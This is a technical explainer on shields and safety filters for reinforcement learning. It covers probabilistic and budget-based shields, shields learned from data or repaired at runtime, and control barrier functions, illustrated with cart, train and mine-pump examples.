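A less restrictive shield for the aisles would let the cart drive on in the left aisle but never in the right one, or the reverse. It could also let the cart drive on with probability up to 0.3 in the left aisle and up to 0.7 in the right. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* calls such shields saturated because they enforce the risk limit but could not allow any additional policy without breaking it.

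A saturated shield exists for every finite MDP and every limit that some policy can meet, but the proof does not provide a general way to compute one. The paper approaches one step by step:

1. Start with a shield that allows only the safest actions.
2. Take a recorded run and the choice that the agent wanted to make at the end of it.
3. Suppose the shield allowed that choice too, and compute the violation probability of the riskiest policy it would then permit.
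4. If this probability is within the limit, allow the choice from now on. Otherwise, keep blocking it.
5. Repeat with the next recorded choice.

Once the shield allows the cart to drive on in the left aisle, it can never allow the same in the right one. Early choices can therefore use up the permitted risk even if they are of little use to the agent.

The offline version learns from existing logs. The online version starts without data and updates after every episode. It must not update during an episode, because a new shield would let the cart drive on in whichever aisle it entered first, and the cart would certainly collide.

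One experiment used a power-management system that serves requests from a battery. A greedy agent, trained without regard to safety, reached a bad state with probability 0.479. These are the probabilities with each shield, with the share of actions it allowed in brackets:

| Shield | Limit 0.01 | Limit 0.05 | Limit 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safest actions only | 0 (77%) | 0 (77%) | 0 (77%) |
| Additive delta-shield | 0.479 (100%) | 0.479 (100%) | 0.479 (100%) |
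| Online | 0.010 (79%) | 0.047 (84%) | 0.062 (87%) |
| Offline | 0.010 (79%) | 0.050 (85%) | 0.097 (91%) |
| Offline, without memory | 0.009 (79%) | 0.044 (84%) | 0.155 (92%) |

The additive delta-shield limits the difference, rather than the ratio, between an action's risk and that of the safest action. It had no effect here because no single action exceeded its cut-off, even though the actions together led to failure almost half the time. The online shield stayed within every limit and was almost as permissive as the offline one. Its figures come from simulated episodes of 50 steps, so they omit later failures, but the proof covers those failures too.

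The shield without memory decides from the current state alone. It needs less data because one decision covers every run that reaches that state. It worked well here, but in a drone task with a limit of 0.2 it allowed a greedy agent only 24% of its actions, compared with 66% for the offline shield with memory.

Shields built from past runs help little if the agent rarely repeats itself. When the agent acted at random in the drone task, the online and offline shields were no more permissive than a shield that allows only the safest actions. The additive delta-shield was more permissive and stayed within the risk limit of 0.2, though nothing guaranteed that it would.

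The method also requires exact transition probabilities. The largest model tested had 87,000 states. In the main comparison of computational overhead, the online shield checked at least 700 actions per second, but it slowed down as episodes got longer.

### Letting the agent declare its risks

An agent could also tell the shield in advance how much risk it intends to take on each path. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent a budget q, the violation probability it may still incur. At the start, q equals the limit for the whole run. With each action a, the agent also declares a budget q(s′) for every state s′ that might come next. The shield accepts only declarations that satisfy two conditions:

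- Σ P(s′ | s, a) · q(s′) ≤ q. The average of the new budgets must not exceed the current one.
- q(s′) ≥ m(s′). Each new budget must cover the least risk from that state, here over an unlimited horizon. An unsafe state therefore needs a budget of 1.

In the chain with a limit of 0.1, taking B in S0 requires 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × q(S1) ≤ 0.1. q(S1) must therefore be 0, so the agent has to take A from then on. If B had a risk of 0.05, the agent could still take a risk of up to 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053, after surviving it.

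In the aisle example, the cart has a budget of 0.5 at the junction. It can declare 1 for the left aisle and 0 for the right one, then drive on only if the signal sends it left. It can also do the reverse or divide the budget differently. The shield therefore allows every safe policy and blocks the unsafe one.

This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns shields that must evaluate a policy from a single run. Here the agent declares its budgets for both aisles before it enters either, which gives the shield the missing information. However, the agent must learn to declare budgets, so engineers cannot simply add this shield to a finished policy.

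Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the agent can learn this way respects the limit, including during training. The best of them also earns as much reward as the best policy that meets the limit without a shield, provided that the values of m are exact. In practice, software approximates these values, and any error must be an overestimate. Ordinary dynamic programming over an unlimited horizon starts at 0 and approaches the true risk from below, so stopping early would understate it. The researchers therefore use a variant that also provides an upper bound.

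The budget produces the same optimum as the Lagrangian method without the violations that method needs to find it. With the same limit of 0.01 collisions per trip, the delivery cart can again take the short route on one trip in five, but it keeps to the limit from the first trip. Over 7,500 trips, it would have at most 75 collisions on average, compared with about 375 in the earlier calculation. Unlike the Lagrangian method, however, the shield must be given the short route's 5% collision risk in advance.

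They tested the shield on six simulated tasks with limits from 0.001 to 0.05, including a version of *Pac-Man* whose safety model had more than 100,000 states. The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training in every task. Two constrained learning methods, a Lagrangian version of PPO and constrained policy optimisation, also seemed to learn the limits, but neither earned a high reward in every task. The shielded agent usually learned slightly more slowly than unshielded PPO, and much more slowly in two tasks where the direct route led through lava and it had to find a safe detour.

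*ProSh* (2025) uses budgets without a model by training a neural network to estimate the least risk. Its guarantee depends on that network's accuracy, and its theory covers only deterministic environments. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps a model but learns the probabilities from data, as the next section explains.

### Choosing the shield, the horizon and the threshold

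If the probabilities are known and the agent has not yet been trained, a budget is the best choice because it enforces the limit without ruling out the best policy. An online or offline shield can enforce a limit for a finished policy that tends to repeat its runs. A threshold shield is simpler and works with any agent, but the designer has to set the threshold well below the risk acceptable for the whole task.

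Könighofer and colleagues suggest setting the horizon to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time that a safety procedure takes. The horizon must be at least as long as the slowest escape from danger. If the cart brakes evenly from 2 metres per second on a wet floor, it takes 4 metres and 4 seconds to stop, which is 40 steps at ten steps per second. With a horizon of ten steps, the shield would calculate a risk of zero for a person standing 3 metres ahead, although the cart could no longer stop in time.

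A long horizon also has a drawback, because errors in the shield's model accumulate as they do in a planner's. With an error of 0.001 per step, the total error over 20 steps can reach about 0.02, which exceeds a threshold of 0.01.

The acceptable risk for the whole task determines the threshold. If the horizon counts down to the end of the task, each decision adds at most the threshold to the risk that the safest actions would have left, so the total risk is at most the number of decisions times the threshold. In the chain, a limit of 0.1 over four decisions requires a threshold of 0.025, which blocks B entirely. Over 1,000 decisions, the same limit requires a threshold of 0.0001. A budget leaves the agent much more freedom than a threshold this strict.

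Designers should also convert yearly targets into limits per trip. For a 95% chance of no collision in a year of 2,000 trips, the collision probability per trip can be at most about 0.000026, which is far below the limits in these experiments.

Some designers adjust the shield during training. Jansen and colleagues weaken the shield when the agent stops making progress and restore it once progress resumes. Könighofer and colleagues suggest tightening the threshold when the agent learns behaviour that brings it close to danger, and relaxing it as the agent becomes more competent. Such changes can help exploration, but the proof that learning converges assumes a fixed shield. An agent may also stall because the only way forward is dangerous, so the designer should set a maximum threshold in advance and use it to calculate the total risk.

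## Keeping a shield valid when the environment is unknown or changes

A shield that limits risk needs the probabilities of what may go wrong, and an absolute shield needs a list of everything that can happen. Engineers often choose reinforcement learning because they have neither. Suppose a shield must keep the cart's collision rate at or below 1% per trip. If its model assigns the short route a collision probability of 1% when the true probability is 5%, the shield will let the cart take that route every time. A cart that does so will collide five times as often as the limit allows.

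A shield's model can be wrong from the start or become wrong later, as when forklifts appear on the long route. The remedies differ in what engineers must know beforehand, which guarantees still hold until the shield is updated, how they detect a wrong model while the system runs, and how the system then responds.

### Guard against every plausible probability

Engineers who can sample every action in every state, for example in a simulator, can replace each unknown probability with an interval. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* builds a shield from such intervals in three steps:

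1. Count how often each next state followed each action, and compute an interval that contains the true probability with high confidence.
2. Compute the least risk from every state under the worst probabilities that the intervals allow.
3. Give the agent a risk budget, as with known probabilities, but check its declarations against the worst probabilities too.

Suppose the cart collides on 50 of 1,000 simulated trips along the short route. The PAC learning margin, which comes from Hoeffding's inequality, is √(ln(2/δ′) / (2n)) on either side of the observed 5% for n trips. An engineer who wants 95% confidence in a model with 100 unknown probabilities can let each interval fail with probability δ′ = 0.05/100 = 0.0005. The margin is then √(ln 4,000 / 2,000), or about 0.064, so the collision probability lies between 0 and 11.4%. With 20,000 trips and the same frequency, it lies between 3.6% and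 6.4%. The paper uses Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are narrower for rare events and would give about 3% to 8% after 1,000 trips.

Step 2 adds an opponent to the usual risk calculation. The agent chooses the action, and the opponent chooses the probabilities P from within the intervals:

β(s) = min over a of max over P of Σ P(s′) · β(s′)

In unsafe states, β(s) is 1. Suppose an action can lead to a collision (3 to 8%), a skid (5 to 15%) or a safe arrival (80 to 95%), and even the best driving after a skid leaves a 40% risk. The opponent first raises the collision probability to 8%. It then raises the skid probability to only 12%, because safe arrival must keep at least 80%. The worst-case risk is 0.08 + 0.12 × 0.4, or 12.8%.

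If all the intervals contain the true values, every policy that the shield allows stays within the risk limit during and after learning. If the shield uses exact worst-case risks and the full state, it also allows every policy that would meet the limit under all the probabilities in the intervals. Any excess caution then comes from the width of the intervals, and more data reduces it.

As with PAC learning, data alone cannot rule out an outcome nobody has seen, so the method also needs either a list of possible transitions or a lower bound on their probabilities.

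The paper tests the method on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs and *Pac-Man*, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each action in each state. The interval shields met the risk limit whenever the program could build one from the data. A shield that treated observed frequencies as exact often earned high rewards but frequently exceeded the limit when the number of samples was small or moderate. In a slippery version of *Pac-Man*, small samples gave intervals so wide that no shield could meet the limit. Each safety figure comes from only 15 episodes in each of three training runs, which is too few to confirm a small risk, so the guarantee depends on the proof.

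The agent starts learning only once the shield exists, but nothing protects the data collection before that, so the data should come from a simulator or existing logs. As long as the model holds, the agent always has a permitted action and needs no fallback. However, the intervals are not updated after deployment, so they can become wrong if the environment changes. Operators can compare recent frequencies with the intervals, but this is slow for rare events. If forklifts raised the collision probability to 10%, it would take about 3,200 trips and 320 collisions to distinguish it from an upper bound of 6.4% using Hoeffding's inequality. Narrower intervals would still require dozens of collisions. Near misses and wheel slip are better warning signs because they happen more often.

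### Update the shield as data arrive

In a real warehouse, engineers cannot put the cart in any state they like and try every action a thousand times. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the data that the agent collects during ordinary training. Engineers need to know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. Every 1,000 episodes, the program re-estimates the probabilities and computes a new threshold shield, with a risk limit of 5% over 100 steps. If no action meets the limit, the shield allows those whose risk is within one percentage point of the lowest.

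At the start there are no data, so almost every action looks too risky and the shield relies mainly on this fallback. How often the shield uses the fallback later is a useful sign of how well the model fits. In four of the five test environments, most versions of the method seldom needed the fallback after one or two updates. In the fifth, an aircraft had to avoid another plane, whose random movements took longer to learn.

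Safety and exploration conflict. If an action's estimated risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the lower figure and allows it. The robust shield may block a harmless action forever, because the agent never collects the data that would show it is safe.

Brorholt and colleagues let the agent ignore the shield when it explores, which happens on 5% of steps, or about five unprotected random actions in a 100-step episode. When they instead limited exploration to permitted actions, the agent stopped trying new routes once the shield had accepted one, so it missed better routes in two environments.

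The gain in safety was largest in two environments. In *crossroads*, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one where it may slip. In *gravity*, it collects rewards near a well that can pull it in. These are the results for the final policies, averaged over 100 training runs:

| | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
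| No shield | 9.57 | 40.1% | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Adaptive robust shield | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 3.9% |

With a shield that used the true probabilities, the agent earned a reward of 19.86 in *gravity*, and 4.5% of episodes were unsafe. Not knowing the probabilities therefore reduced the agent's reward there by more than half but did not make it less safe. The default estimator behind these figures has no statistical guarantee. Hoeffding intervals do, but they needed more data and sometimes stayed too wide to be useful.

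Caution did not always make the agent safer. In the aircraft task, the agent found a mediocre route early and flew it often, so the route's intervals became narrow. The robust shield then rated this route above safer ones with less data. More frequent updates had mixed effects. Updating every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000 raised the share of unsafe episodes in the aircraft task from 7.0% to 12.9%, but lowered it in *gravity* from 8.2% to zero. Extending the shield's horizon in *gravity* from 6 steps to 200 cut the share of unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but also cut the reward from 24.61 to 1.24. In *crossroads*, shields with horizons of 75 steps or fewer let the agent take the dangerous road.

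The method assumes that the true probabilities stay fixed. If they change, old data can leave the shield relying on a narrow interval that excludes the true probability. Suppose the cart has made 10,000 trips with a 5% collision rate, and the rate then doubles to 10%. After 1,000 more trips, the pooled estimate is 5.5%, and the Hoeffding interval with the same δ′ runs from 3.5% to 7.4%, which excludes the true rate. An engineer who expects change should discard old data or give it less weight, although this widens the intervals.

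### Learn the structure of a black box

Sometimes engineers don't even know which transitions are possible. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, build the model from the agent's recorded actions and observations. They adapt RPNI, an algorithm that learns automata from examples:

1. The program arranges the recorded runs in a tree, so that each different history leads to its own state.
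2. It merges two states if the records after one do not contradict the records after the other.
3. It solves the usual safety game on the merged automaton and updates the shield.

Merging lets the shield block dangers in places where the agent has not yet encountered them. Suppose the cart once drove forward twice from a doorway and hit a wall. If another history leads to a state whose records match those of the doorway, the program merges the two states. The shield then blocks the second move forward there too.

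With little data, nearly all states look alike, and merging them carelessly would make the shield block harmless actions. Waga and colleagues therefore merge two states only if they share a long enough recorded sequence. They also count an action with no record as safe, since the shield would otherwise block everything new. As a result, the shield usually can't guard against a new kind of danger until it has caused a violation.

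In seven simulated tasks, with 30 training runs each, this shield led to fewer unsafe training episodes than either no shield or an earlier black-box method. Compared with no shield, it reduced unsafe episodes by 77% in a car-racing game but only 20% on a grid shared with a randomly moving robot. On that grid, the final controllers were safe in 73% of test episodes, compared with 80% for those trained without a shield. Waga and colleagues suggest that the shield had blocked useful exploration along with the dangerous moves. In a taxi task, the shield raised the share of safe test episodes from 57% to 100%.

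Their safety theorem applies only in the limit, after the agent has tried every permitted action in long enough episodes. Until then, the shield reduces violations but does not rule them out. An unexpected outcome shows that the automaton is wrong, and the next update takes that outcome into account. However, the method assumes that the same moves by the agent and the environment always have the same result. If the records contain two identical histories with different outcomes, perhaps because the floor has become oily, another update will not help, and the engineer has to add the missing information to the observations.

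### Tighten the numbers inside a finished proof

Engineers often know the form of the physical laws but not the constants in them. They can prove safety once for all constants within certain bounds, then use measurements to narrow those bounds while the system runs. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a train that must stop before a given point.

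The train's real acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration, θ is how strongly the train responds and φ is a constant disturbance. If B is the strongest braking command, the train can rely on a braking rate of at least

b = θ_low · B − φ_high

and needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop from speed v. The shield permits a command only if the train could still stop in time after following it for one control cycle. Otherwise the fallback is full braking.

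For a train at 40 metres per second with B = 1 m/s², initial bounds of θ_low = 0.7 and φ_high = 0.1 give b = 0.6, and the shield reserves 1,333 metres. Once measurements tighten the bounds to 0.9 and 0.05, b rises to 0.85 and the shield needs to reserve only 941 metres, so the train can run at full speed for almost 400 metres longer.

Because the proof covers any valid bounds, the guarantee holds before, during and after an update. Feng and colleagues also require that tighter bounds never turn a safe state into an unsafe one. New knowledge can therefore make the shield more permissive but cannot leave the train without a safe action.

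The measurements contain noise, so each new bound has a small chance of being wrong. The designer limits the total failure probability for the whole operation, for example to one in a million, and each update uses up part of it. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s² and each update may fail with probability 10⁻⁷. A single measurement then needs a margin of 0.52 m/s², while the average of 100 independent measurements needs 0.052 m/s². Ten such updates reach the limit, and the bounds can't be updated after that.

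An agent could bias this calculation by taking many measurements and keeping only the most favourable. To prevent this, the choice of measurements must not depend on their values, and no measurement may count again in a later control cycle. The agent can still learn when to use its budget and how to weight the measurements, because a poor choice makes the train slower but not less safe.

The method can also handle an unknown that varies with position, such as the slope of the track, if engineers know how fast it can change. But in the train example θ and φ are constants, and the program can tighten a bound but never loosen it. If rain lowers θ to 0.6 while φ stays at 0.05, the train needs about 1,455 metres to stop, but the shield still reserves 941. The operator therefore needs a separate check that measured braking agrees with the bounds.

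Other shields assume that the hidden condition varies between episodes. The shield in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) samples several actions and uses a learned model to predict where each would lead. An action that passes its test keeps the next state safe with probability above 1 − δ. If none passes, the shield takes the action with the largest predicted safety margin, but the probability bound may not hold for that step. The train's brakes are a stronger fallback because the proof covers them.

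### Combine shields computed in advance

A robot in an unfamiliar building may have an exact model of its own motion but no map of the obstacles. For this case, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, divide the area the robot can see into cells and compute one shield for an obstacle in each cell before the robot sets off. A grid of 20 × 20 cells needs 400 shields, whereas preparing for every combination of obstacles would take 2⁴⁰⁰.

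When the robot sees several obstacles, the program combines their shields:

1. In each state, it keeps only the actions that all the relevant shields allow.
2. It removes states with no action left, then actions that could lead to those states, and repeats this until nothing changes.

The second step is necessary because the shield for one obstacle may allow only a left turn while the shield for another allows only a right turn. Each shield is correct on its own, but no action satisfies both, so the robot has to avoid that state.

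As the robot moves, it may see an obstacle so close that the new shield does not cover the robot's current position. Corsi and colleagues prepare for this by treating everything outside the visible area as an obstacle, so every shield can keep the robot safe inside the area it has already seen. The old shield stays in force as a fallback until a new one covers the robot's position.

This handover is provably safe if the obstacles stand still. A forklift that drives into the area breaks that assumption. It would appear as an obstacle in a cell that had just been free, but by then the old shield might already have led the robot into the forklift's path.

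In 70 simulated navigation tasks, combining shields was up to five times faster than computing a new one from scratch. It still took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average, while the simulated robot's control step was 0.1 seconds. A real robot would have to wait or rely on the old shield during this delay. The simulated robot also sometimes got stuck, which its safety requirement allowed.

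### Track every state the agent might be in

All these methods assume that the shield has access to the current state. But a sensor may be unable to distinguish two neighbouring cells, even when an action that is safe in one would cause a crash in the other. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* therefore tracks the set of states that fit the actions and observations so far. It allows an action only if the agent could still stay safe after any observation that might follow.

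The shield does not depend on probabilities. A state that is possible but very unlikely restricts the agent as much as the most likely one, so the engineer only needs to know which transitions and observations can occur. If the agent only has to avoid danger, the model may include transitions that never happen, which only make the shield stricter. If the agent must also be able to reach a goal, the model must contain exactly the transitions that can occur, because an extra one could create a route in the model that does not exist in the environment.

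The agent can gather information so that the shield blocks fewer actions. In one test, the agent had a limited field of view and had to get past a faster robot, but it could use a step to scan the whole grid. At one point the shield blocked moves to the south and east, so the agent scanned instead, which narrowed down where the other robot might be. However, agents that received the set of possible states as an input but had no shield still took unsafe actions.

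If an observation fits none of the states in the set, the set becomes empty and the model must be wrong. The system then needs a fallback that does not depend on the set, such as stopping. A false reading can also remove the true state but leave others. The set then looks normal, but the shield guards against the dangers of states the agent is not in.

### Repair the specification when an assumption fails

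Sometimes the environment breaks a rule that no new number can fix. Georgescu and colleagues write the assumptions as part of a GR(1) formula and check them at every step. Their main example is a pump that keeps a mine from flooding but could ignite methane. The specification includes two guarantees and an assumption:

- G(high water → X pump)
- G(methane → X not pump)
- Assumption: high water and methane never occur together.

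If they do occur together, the guarantees require the pump to be on and off at once. The program detects the broken assumption, pauses the agent and starts a repair:

1. It weakens the assumption until it permits what has just happened. Here, it can simply delete it.
2. It checks whether a controller can still meet all the guarantees.
3. If not, it finds a way for the environment to force a violation and weakens the guarantees enough to remove it. It repeats this until a controller exists.
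4. It computes a new shield from the repaired formula.

In the mine, the first guarantee becomes G((high water and not methane) → X pump). Weakening the methane rule would also have resolved the conflict, so logic alone does not determine which rule to weaken. Georgescu and colleagues keep the methane rule because they judge an explosion to be the greater danger.

They prove that the repaired specification permits what has happened, that a controller for it exists, and that the system's current state lies in the new winning region. But the program can meet these conditions by giving up guarantees. It looks for the smallest sufficient change, yet in the worst case it could weaken a guarantee until it requires nothing. Engineers should therefore mark the guarantees that a repair must never weaken, and shut the system down if no repair preserves them.

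The team also tested repair on the submarine game *Seaquest*, in which oxygen suddenly began to run out twice as fast. The policies had trained under the original assumptions. These are the results after the change, averaged over ten training runs for the mine and five for *Seaquest*:

| Shield | Mine: episodes that kept the rules | Mine: reward | *Seaquest*: episodes that kept the rule | *Seaquest*: reward |
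|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0% | −747 | 0% | 0 |
| Repaired during operation | 100% | −765 | 100% | 59 |

For the mine, success meant obeying the repaired rules, so an episode could count as a success even if water rose while methane kept the pump off. In *Seaquest*, the submarine never ran out of oxygen, but the repaired rules no longer required it to rescue divers at depths it could no longer reach. The reward also fell from 225 in training to 59. The repair preserved safety, but the policy probably needed retraining to perform well again.

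The original guarantees may not hold until the repair is finished, and the fallback is to pause. This works in a simulator, but in a real mine the water keeps rising during the pause. Georgescu and colleagues acknowledge that repairs can become slow when specifications are large or repairs are frequent. A real system therefore needs a holding action that stays safe without the broken assumption.

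Some assumptions can be broken without any finite record proving it. For example, to guarantee that high water eventually clears, the specification has to assume that methane will be absent for two steps in a row infinitely often. The program can therefore only issue a warning after a long wait.

### Does adaptation give up the guarantee?

Georgescu and colleagues defend shields that change with the data against the objection that such shields guarantee nothing, since a later version could allow actions that the current one forbids. They argue that a fixed shield's guarantee also ends when an assumption fails, and does so without warning. A repair at least records which rules changed and why. This is a good reason to repair a shield rather than do nothing, but someone still has to decide whether the weaker rules are acceptable.

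Feng and colleagues can answer the objection more strongly, because their safety condition never changes and one failure probability, fixed in advance, covers all the updates together. The objection then applies only to the assumptions behind the proof, such as the assumption that brakes respond the same way in the rain.

Brorholt and colleagues accept that some violations may be unavoidable during training and aim to keep them few. They argue that the usual alternative, collecting data first and building the shield afterwards, leaves the agent unprotected throughout the first stage. Waga and colleagues also promise fewer violations during training, but not zero. Neither method suits a system in which the first violation could kill someone, unless the early training takes place in a simulator.

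*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives a statistical guarantee whose strength depends on the chosen confidence. At 95% confidence, there may be a 5% chance that some interval misses the true value, in which case the risk limit is no longer proven. With a limit of 1%, the overall chance of a violation could then be as high as 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6%. In the model with 100 unknown probabilities, raising the confidence to 99.9% lowers δ′ from 0.0005 to 0.00001. By Hoeffding's formula, keeping the same margins then takes only 47% more samples, and the bound on the overall chance of a violation falls to about 1.1%.

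## Robots and vehicles: safety filters, certificates and tests

A shield computed from a game looks up the agent's state in a finite table. A real cart's position, speed and braking command can each take any value within a range, so no table can list them all. For such systems, control engineers use a safety filter, which checks each command and corrects it if it is unsafe. Like a post-shield, the filter is independent of the policy, as *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), an overview of the field, explains.

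### Dividing the states into cells

Engineers can still build a table if they divide the range of states into cells. A common example is a ball that a player must keep bouncing. In the version in *Uppaal Coshy* (2025), which presents a tool for computing such shields, the player decides every 0.1 seconds whether to hit the ball. A hit works only if the ball is at least 4 metres up, and each bounce on the ground takes away a random part of its speed. The shield must keep the ball from coming to rest. A program can compute it in three steps:

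1. It divides the possible heights and velocities into small rectangular cells.
2. For every cell and action, it finds the cells that the ball might be in at the next decision.
3. It solves the usual safety game, with cells as positions.

Step 2 is difficult because each cell contains infinitely many states. Guaranteed reachability analysis calculates a region certain to contain every outcome. Sampling simulates the ball from a few points in the cell, which is faster but can miss an outcome. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) reports that sampling took 19 minutes for the ball and guaranteed analysis 41 hours. The grid needed about 520,000 cells because on much coarser grids the program marked every cell unsafe.

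*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) tested how much sampling a shield needs. At the lowest sampling setting, the shield allowed an unsafe run. The next setting took only 24 seconds longer to compute, and the estimated probability of safety was between 99.9999% and 100%. This is strong statistical evidence, but it does not prove that every run is safe.

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 divisions per variable, two variables give 10,000 cells, and eight, enough for a simple aircraft model, give 10¹⁶. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a standard method in control engineering, has the same problem because it computes a value for every point on a grid. *Efficient Shield Synthesis* shows that a change of variables can make a much coarser grid sufficient. For the ball, one pair of variables gave a usable shield, but another made every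 cell unsafe.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function replaces the table with a formula. It is a function h of the state that is zero or positive in safe states and negative elsewhere, so the states with h ≥ 0 are the continuous counterpart of a winning region. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, add a condition that makes it possible to stay there. In every state, the machine must have some command for which

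ḣ ≥ −αh

- ḣ is the rate at which h changes under that command.
- α is a positive constant. The full definition allows any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at zero.

The inequality lets h fall quickly while it is large, more slowly as it approaches zero, and not at all once it is zero. A system that starts in a safe state and always obeys the inequality therefore remains safe. Ames and colleagues state this as a theorem for controllers whose commands vary smoothly enough with the state, provided that the slope of h is not zero at the boundary of the safe set. If a disturbance pushes the system slightly outside the set, h becomes negative, and the inequality requires it to rise again.

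Suppose the cart is driving toward a wall at speed v, the wall is d metres away, and the brakes can slow the cart by at most 2 m/s². The obvious choice, h = d, does not work. At 2 m/s the cart needs 1 metre to stop, so half a metre from the wall a collision is unavoidable although h is still positive. Subtracting the stopping distance solves this:

h = d − v²/(2 × 2) = d − v²/4

If the cart accelerates at a rate a, which is negative when it brakes, then d changes at the rate −v and v at the rate a. This gives ḣ = −v − va/2. With α = 1, the inequality becomes

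a ≤ 2(h/v − 1)

At a speed of 2 m/s, the limits are:

| Distance to the wall | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 4 | 2 m/s² |
| 3 m | 2 | 0 (hold speed) |
| 2 m | 1 | −1 m/s² (half braking) |
| 1 m | 0 | −2 m/s² (full braking) |

Full braking keeps h constant, so it satisfies the inequality in every safe state and the filter always has an allowed command to send. If the policy proposes an allowed acceleration, the filter passes it on; otherwise it sends the closest allowed one. For example, when the policy proposes 1 m/s² at a distance of 2 metres, the filter sends −1 m/s². For a machine with several commands, such as steering and braking, finding the closest safe combination is usually a small optimisation problem that software can solve at every control step.

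The constant α determines how early the filter intervenes. With α = 4, the cart could still accelerate at 2 m/s² when it is 2 metres from the wall, and it would have to brake harder later. The set of safe states is the same for both values.

### How the guarantee can fail

The filter's calculation depends on the braking strength. On the wet floor from the earlier example, the cart can slow by only 0.5 m/s² and needs 4 metres to stop. A filter that still assumes 2 m/s² lets the cart hold its speed until it is 3 metres from the wall. Even braking as hard as the floor allows, the cart then hits the wall at 1 m/s. A cautious lower bound on braking strength prevents this, as with the train in the previous section.

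The theorem also assumes that the filter adjusts the command continuously, but a computer does so at intervals. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) points out that, between two updates, a system can enter a state from which it cannot recover. Suppose α is 20, the filter updates every 0.1 seconds, and the cart is 1.1 metres from the wall at 2 m/s. Then h is 0.1, and the inequality allows the cart to hold its speed. At the next update the cart is 0.9 metres away and can no longer stop in time. To prevent this, the paper enlarges the danger region so that a system outside the enlarged region cannot reach the original one within one interval.

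The inequality also has a version for systems that update in steps, which *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) uses:

h at the next update ≥ γ × h now, with γ between 0 and 1

After k updates, h is at least γᵏ times its starting value, so h is never negative at an update. With γ = 0.9, the cart at 1.1 metres would have to brake at about 1.9 m/s² instead of holding its speed.

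If commands take effect 0.2 seconds late, a cart heading for a wall at 2 m/s gets 0.4 metres closer before it responds. Late sensor readings cause the same error. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) applies its safety condition to the state predicted for the moment when the command takes effect, with an extra margin if the prediction may be wrong. The cart must also start in a state where it stays safe for the first 0.2 seconds, because no command can affect it before then.

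Sometimes no command satisfies the filter because two barriers conflict. If a forklift is following the cart closely, one barrier may require the cart to brake at 1 m/s² or more to avoid hitting the wall, while another limits braking to 0.5 m/s² so that the forklift doesn't hit the cart. The engineer then needs a single barrier that covers both dangers.

A poorly chosen barrier can also require harder braking than the vehicle can manage. Ames and colleagues describe exponential barrier functions, which make h = d usable by limiting its second derivative. One version for the cart requires a ≤ d − 2v. At 3 metres from the wall and 3 m/s, the cart would have to brake at 3 m/s², which it cannot do. The barrier causes this problem, since the cart's real brakes could stop it within 2.25 metres.

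### Keeping a backup manoeuvre ready

Engineers may be unable to write down a suitable h for a walking robot or an aircraft. Ames and colleagues construct one from an emergency manoeuvre, such as swerving or hard braking. They define h as the smallest safety margin the machine would have during the manoeuvre if it started now. For the cart, the margin is the distance to the wall and the manoeuvre is full braking, which gives d − v²/4 again.

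Model-predictive shielding does without a formula and simulates the manoeuvre at every step. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, gives this procedure:

1. Predict the state after one step of the learned policy.
2. From that state, simulate a backup policy for up to N steps.
3. If the backup policy safely reaches a state where it can keep the robot safe indefinitely, such as standing still, let the learned policy act.
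4. Otherwise, let the backup policy act.

The robot starts in a state where the backup policy can keep it safe. After that, either the learned policy takes it to another such state, or the backup policy continues a manoeuvre that has already passed the check. By induction, the robot is always safe.

With steps of 0.1 seconds, a cart moving at 2 m/s is allowed to hold its speed at 1.3 metres from the wall, because it will be at 1.1 metres after the step and needs only 1 metre to stop. At 1.1 metres the check fails, so the cart brakes fully and stops 10 centimetres from the wall. A barrier with α = 1 would have slowed it from 3 metres. Intervening later leaves the policy more freedom but makes the braking abrupt.

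The check covers only the current situation, so its running time grows linearly with N, and the robot can enter a building that nobody modelled in advance. If the check takes too long, the robot can safely use the backup policy instead. Even the part of the backup policy that stops the robot can be trained with reinforcement learning, because the simulation tests it before the robot relies on it.

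The proof assumes that the dynamics are deterministic and known exactly, and that the robot perceives obstacles accurately. Some resting states are also unstable. For example, a pole balanced on a cart will fall after the slightest disturbance, so Bastani adds feedback control to keep it upright. Backup policies also ignore the task, so *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses a planner to find safe recovery actions while making progress on it.

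The simplex architecture is more general. It combines a high-performance controller that may be impossible to verify, a simpler verified controller, and a switch that hands control from the first to the second. Its safety depends on the switching rule, because switching too late leaves the system in a state that the verified controller cannot handle.

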